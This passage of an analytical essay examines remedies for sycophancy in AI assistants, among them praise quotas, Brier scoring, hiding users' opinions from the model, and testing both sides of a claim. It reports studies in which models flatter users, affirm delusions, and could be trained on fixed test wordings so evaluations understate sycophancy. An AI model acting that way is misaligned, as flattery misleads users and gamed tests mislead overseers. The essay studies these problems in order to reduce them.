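A developer could also limit how much praise an assistant gives. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, study people who report their preferences on many questions. In one example, two people vote on each question and may say whether they care strongly or mildly. On a single question, anyone who wants to win will claim to care strongly. If people may make that claim on only half the questions, they do best to save it for the ones they do care strongly about.

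In general, each person has to report preferences in the proportions in which they really occur. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of questions grows, people can report almost everything truthfully and have no reason to do otherwise. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the definition of approximate truthfulness, but the share of lies still shrinks toward zero.

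For drafts, the rule would require the assistant to praise exactly three in ten. Suppose it can tell good drafts from bad ones perfectly and praises as accurately as the quota allows. A batch of 10 will often contain more or fewer than three good drafts, so the assistant must sometimes praise bad drafts and sometimes leave good ones unpraised. On average, 81% of the drafts it praises are good, and its praise has a likelihood ratio of about 10. In a batch of 100, chance variation matters less, so about 94% of the praised drafts are good and the ratio is about 36.

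The quota has to match the share of submitted work that is good. If only one draft in ten were good, an assistant that had to praise three in ten would give two-thirds of its praise to bad drafts. If half were good, two of every five good drafts would get no praise. A company would also be tempted to set a generous quota. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a professor with three students who puts the best two in one group without ranking them, because the middle student would be unlikely to get a job if employers saw the full order. They suggest that this may be one reason for grade inflation at elite universities.

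Even a well-chosen quota can't ensure that the praise goes to the right drafts. The theorem is about people reporting their own preferences, whereas an assistant would be reporting a fact that matters to somebody else. Jackson and Sonnenschein note that a nearly truthful outcome still exists in that case, but there may also be outcomes that are far from truthful. An assistant could hand out its quota of praise at random, and users would learn to ignore its praise. It might also favor paying subscribers if pleasing them brought in more money than pleasing everyone else.

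A quota makes much less sense for agreement, because a lawyer who makes twenty correct claims about deposits should hear "yes" twenty times. A quota on sympathy would make it scarce, as Perry says human empathy is, but only by refusing comfort to some people because others had asked first.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Instead of rationing compliments, a developer could have the assistant state the probability that a story is good, then reward it for accuracy. The reward needs care, since many natural ones encourage exaggeration. A proper scoring rule is one under which stating an honest probability gives the best expected score. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It penalizes a stated probability p by

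(p − x)²

where x is 1 if the story turns out to be good and 0 if it doesn't. If the assistant's information supports a probability of q, its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on what the assistant says, so the penalty is smallest when p = q. If q is 0.30, saying 0.30 brings an expected penalty of 0.21, saying 0.60 brings 0.30, and saying 0.95 brings 0.63.

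If the penalty were the plain distance between p and x, the expected penalty at q = 0.30 would be 0.30 + 0.40p. The assistant would minimize it by reporting 0, which is harsher than the evidence justifies. A developer who used this rule to prevent flattery would produce overconfident criticism.

The Brier score also separates informative assistants from cautious ones. An assistant that gave every draft a probability of 0.30 would be right on average, and its average penalty would be 0.210. If assistant A replaced its praise and its silence with the correct probabilities, 0.31 and 0.18, its average penalty would be almost the same, at 0.209. If assistant B did this with its own correct probabilities, its average penalty would be 0.143.

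A bonus for pleasing users would inflate these numbers. If the developer subtracts bp from the penalty because users enjoy high scores, the assistant does best by stating q + b/2, up to a maximum of 1. At b = 0.4, a story with a 30% chance of being good gets a score of 50%. A user who knew the bonus could subtract the extra 20 points. But every story with a true probability of 80% or more would get 100%, so the user couldn't work out the true probabilities of those stories.

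Someone also has to supply the outcome. For the landlord's deadline, the developer can look up the law. For a story, it could use several editors' verdicts, as long as it told users that "good" meant "these editors would like it". Sympathy has no comparable outcome, so the developer can't score it this way.

### Hiding what the user thinks

An assistant can't defer to an opinion it hasn't seen. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as statements of varying certainty, then gave both versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two AI graders scored the replies for agreement, flattery and similar behavior. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher.

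The researchers then compared ways of reducing sycophancy when the user made a statement. The figures below come from their statistical model, and lower values mean less sycophancy.

| What the researchers did | Estimated sycophancy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.13 |
| Told the model to answer "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 |
| Had the model restate the claim as a question, then answer | 0.16 |
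| Had another model turn the claim into a question and pass on only the question | −0.55 |

The last method worked best, probably because the answering model never saw that the user held an opinion. Attributing the opinion to someone else helped much less. In a separate comparison, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" lowered the estimate from 1.42 to 1.19, while the plain instruction lowered it to 0.73.

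The experiment can't show whether agreement became better evidence of truth, because none of the questions had a right answer. But arithmetic suggests that it would. If an assistant answers a yes-or-no question without knowing the user's view, its agreement with the user is only as reliable as its answers. An assistant that is right 85% of the time, whichever answer is correct, would agree with 85% of true claims and 15% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 5.7. If it agreed with a user who was 80% sure about the deposit, that user could become 96% sure.

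Hiding the opinion also seems safer than rewording it. Dubois and colleagues found that models deferred more when the user sounded surer, as did Bhalla and Gligorić. But Parikh found that "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in nearly every model, so a user who tries to sound neutral by sounding unsure could make the problem worse. A question like "How long does a landlord have to return a deposit?" states no opinion, so the user doesn't have to decide how sure to sound.

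The same method could hide who wrote a story. The company could send the draft to a separate copy of the model, without the conversation in which the user said how much the story meant to them. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) offers some support for this. Models that had gone along with simulated users' delusional claims during a conversation criticized the same claims correctly when given them alone. The samples were small, and delusions are easier to reject than mediocre stories.

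A separate judge does lose useful context. For example, it needs to know if a story is for a six-year-old. Dubois and colleagues also warn that rewriting can change what a user meant, especially on medical or emotional subjects. Rewriting "I believe my friend hates me" as "Does the friend hate the user?" leaves out part of what the user is asking for.

### Instructions and training against agreement

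The easiest remedy is to instruct the assistant not to agree so readily. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), mentions a Georgia Tech simulation, publicized in October 2026, in which one such instruction reduced replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%.

That is a large reduction, but it covers only the claims an assistant should reject. Suppose an assistant agrees with 96% of true claims and 40% of false ones, a ratio of 2.4. If an instruction cut both rates by 73.8%, they would fall to about 25% and 10%, and the ratio would stay the same. Preventing agreement with delusions may justify losing some agreement with true claims, since delusions can do serious harm. But a user with an ordinary question would have a less helpful assistant.

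Instructions can also wear off or backfire. When Luthra told models to "be honest" partway through a conversation, they objected to the user's claims at first but affirmed them again within a few turns. Bhalla and Gligorić found that "Do not be sycophantic" made users' hints less influential on some models and more influential on others.

They had more success with worked examples in which the model considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. When users sounded certain, this lowered the effect of a hint on Claude Opus 4.6 from a factor of about 25 to 1.05. But Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected, so the user's opinion still affected its answers, in the opposite direction. It said "yes" only 0.4 times as often when the user leaned toward "yes" as when they leaned toward "no". Even a factor of 1 wouldn't prove that a model was informative, because a model that always answered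 "no" would also achieve it.

#### Testing both sides

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, measured how a remedy for sycophancy affects agreement that an assistant should give. The study gave a small Llama model opposite claims on 25 topics, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". In some cases, testing both sides changed the diagnosis. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but usually rejected the reverse, so it apparently favored books rather than flattering the user. On cats and dogs, it agreed with whichever the user preferred.

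Buchan then pushed the model toward disagreement by adjusting its internal activity, much as Vennemeyer and colleagues had changed flattery. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had been endorsing both sides, compared with 14% for true statements that it had accepted about as often.

The topics where this remedy worked best were nearly all matters of taste, where agreement had no truth to reveal. On established facts, the model had agreed with fewer than 6% of false statements to begin with, and that rate didn't change, but its agreement with true statements fell by 20%. The likelihood ratio of its agreement on facts therefore fell by about a fifth, even though the remedy would have passed a test that measured only sycophancy.

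The model's internal activity differed between the two kinds of agreement, but the adjustment affected both. A method that made better use of this difference might do less damage.

Training can target the problem more directly. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that training Google's PaLM models on artificial examples stopped them from following users' mistaken opinions about simple sums. The method worked best when the researchers first removed claims that the model couldn't judge. Otherwise, the model would presumably have learned when to contradict users without being able to see why. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose for agreement with false claims similarly depends on the developer knowing which claims are false.

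Training may also teach a model to resist a particular phrase. Parikh reports that Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when a user added "right?" to a choice, but 14 points more often when they added "maybe?". Parikh doesn't know why, and four openly documented training processes didn't produce resistance to "right?". But if a developer had trained its model on requests with that wording, a test that used the same wording would suggest that the model no longer agreed too readily, even if it still did when users phrased their requests differently.

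### Keeping the tone kind

An AI can deliver a strict verdict warmly. A company could have one model score a story with the author's identity hidden, and a second model write a friendly reply that must include the score. The reply might read, "The scene at the harbor has real feeling in it. The story scores 3 out of 10, mainly because nothing changes after page two." If every reply were equally kind, only the score would indicate the story's merit.

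Ibrahim and colleagues found errors in models after training them for warmth, which is a reason to settle the verdict on a piece of work before the friendly model sees it. Sun and Wang came closest to testing such a design, since they varied separately whether the assistant complimented the user and whether it changed its position. But when their assistant changed its position, it moved toward the user's view regardless of whether that view had merit.

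A direct test would use stories that editors had already ranked. Readers would see the friendly replies with the scores hidden, rate how kind each reply was, and guess its score. The design works if replies to the worst stories seem as kind as replies to the best, and readers' guesses still follow the editors' ranking. If the guesses cluster around 7 out of 10, the friendly wording is obscuring the low scores. Some users might then remember praise such as "real feeling" and forget a score of 3.

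### Adding a cost on purpose

An assistant loses nothing by saying something, so a company might try to attach a burden to its replies, such as a thirty-second wait before each one. Chakraborty and Harbaugh point out that having to pay to send a message doesn't change what a speaker will say if the amount is the same for every message.

Delaying only compliments doesn't help either. Suppose the company gains 1 from each compliment, whether or not the user deserves it. If it loses 0.5 per compliment because the delay makes users impatient, it still does best when the assistant praises every story. If the loss is 1.5, it does best when the assistant praises none. Delays might even do harm if users gave slower compliments the same unearned trust that people gave effortful promises in Bradley's experiment.

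A quota on attention instead of praise can be informative if the assistant has to choose which drafts to read. If a company offered ten careful readings a day and gave them to the ten most promising drafts out of a thousand, being chosen would be a good sign about the draft. It would show only that the user was quick if the readings went to whoever asked first.

A company could also let its assistant end a conversation, so that staying becomes a choice. Suppose it leaves 1% of conversations about bad stories and 0.5% of those about good ones. It then stays for 99.5% of good stories and 99% of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.005, so a writer learns almost nothing about a story's quality from the assistant staying. Staying is also weak evidence of care, unless a system with no disposition to help the user would leave much more often.

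For approval to be informative, false approval has to cost more than deserved approval. A company could promise to pay a fine, F, whenever editors reject a story that its assistant praised. Suppose the editors check one in twenty of the praised stories and judge 90% of those correctly, and each compliment is again worth $1 to the company. The expected fine is 0.05 × 0.9 × F for praising a bad story and 0.05 × 0.1 × F for praising a good one. The company should therefore stop praising bad stories if F is above about $22, and keep praising good ones if F is below $200.

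This is Spence's condition again, with a range of fines instead of education levels. The range narrows if the editors are less reliable. If they were right only 60% of the time, the fine would have to be between $33 and $50, and if they did no better than a coin toss, no fine would work.

### What users would give up

Replacing assistant A with assistant B would remove 535 compliments for every 1,000 drafts, 490 from bad drafts and 45 from good ones. Many of the people affected would probably be displeased.

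Lee describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were more inclined to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer answers and explained their thinking more fully. An ordinary chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one.

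The result may overstate the drawbacks of calibrated disagreement, because the researchers set up the challenging chatbot to dispute people's views, whereas a calibrated one would agree with users who were right. But people may not notice the benefit of calibrated disagreement. They can feel they have learned something without having a more accurate view, and a writer who avoids a rejection because of honest criticism never sees the rejection letter that would have shown the criticism was right.

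### Who could check

Users can hide their opinion from the assistant without trusting the company. They can open a new conversation with the assistant's memory turned off, ask a neutral question, and present their own story as one of several by strangers. This requires no change to the assistant, but users have to remember to do it each time, and it can't improve the model's judgment.

The other designs need a tester. A tester can check that a company is keeping to a quota by counting praise, without knowing which drafts are good. Checking that the praise goes to the right drafts takes a set of stories with known quality. Checking stated probabilities takes even more data, because the tester has to see whether about 30% of the stories given a 0.30 probability of being good turn out to be good.

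Companies could publish such figures themselves, but they may choose a measure that makes them look good. Willison quotes a sycophancy rate from Anthropic's classifier. That rate would fall to zero if Claude criticized everything, so Anthropic would also need to report how often Claude gave good ideas the praise they deserved.

Outside testing is cheap compared with building a model. Parikh's test of tag questions costs about a dollar per model, although it doesn't measure merit. Parikh recommends changing the wording with each new release so that developers can't train for a fixed set of phrases. A test of praise would need to change its stories for the same reason.
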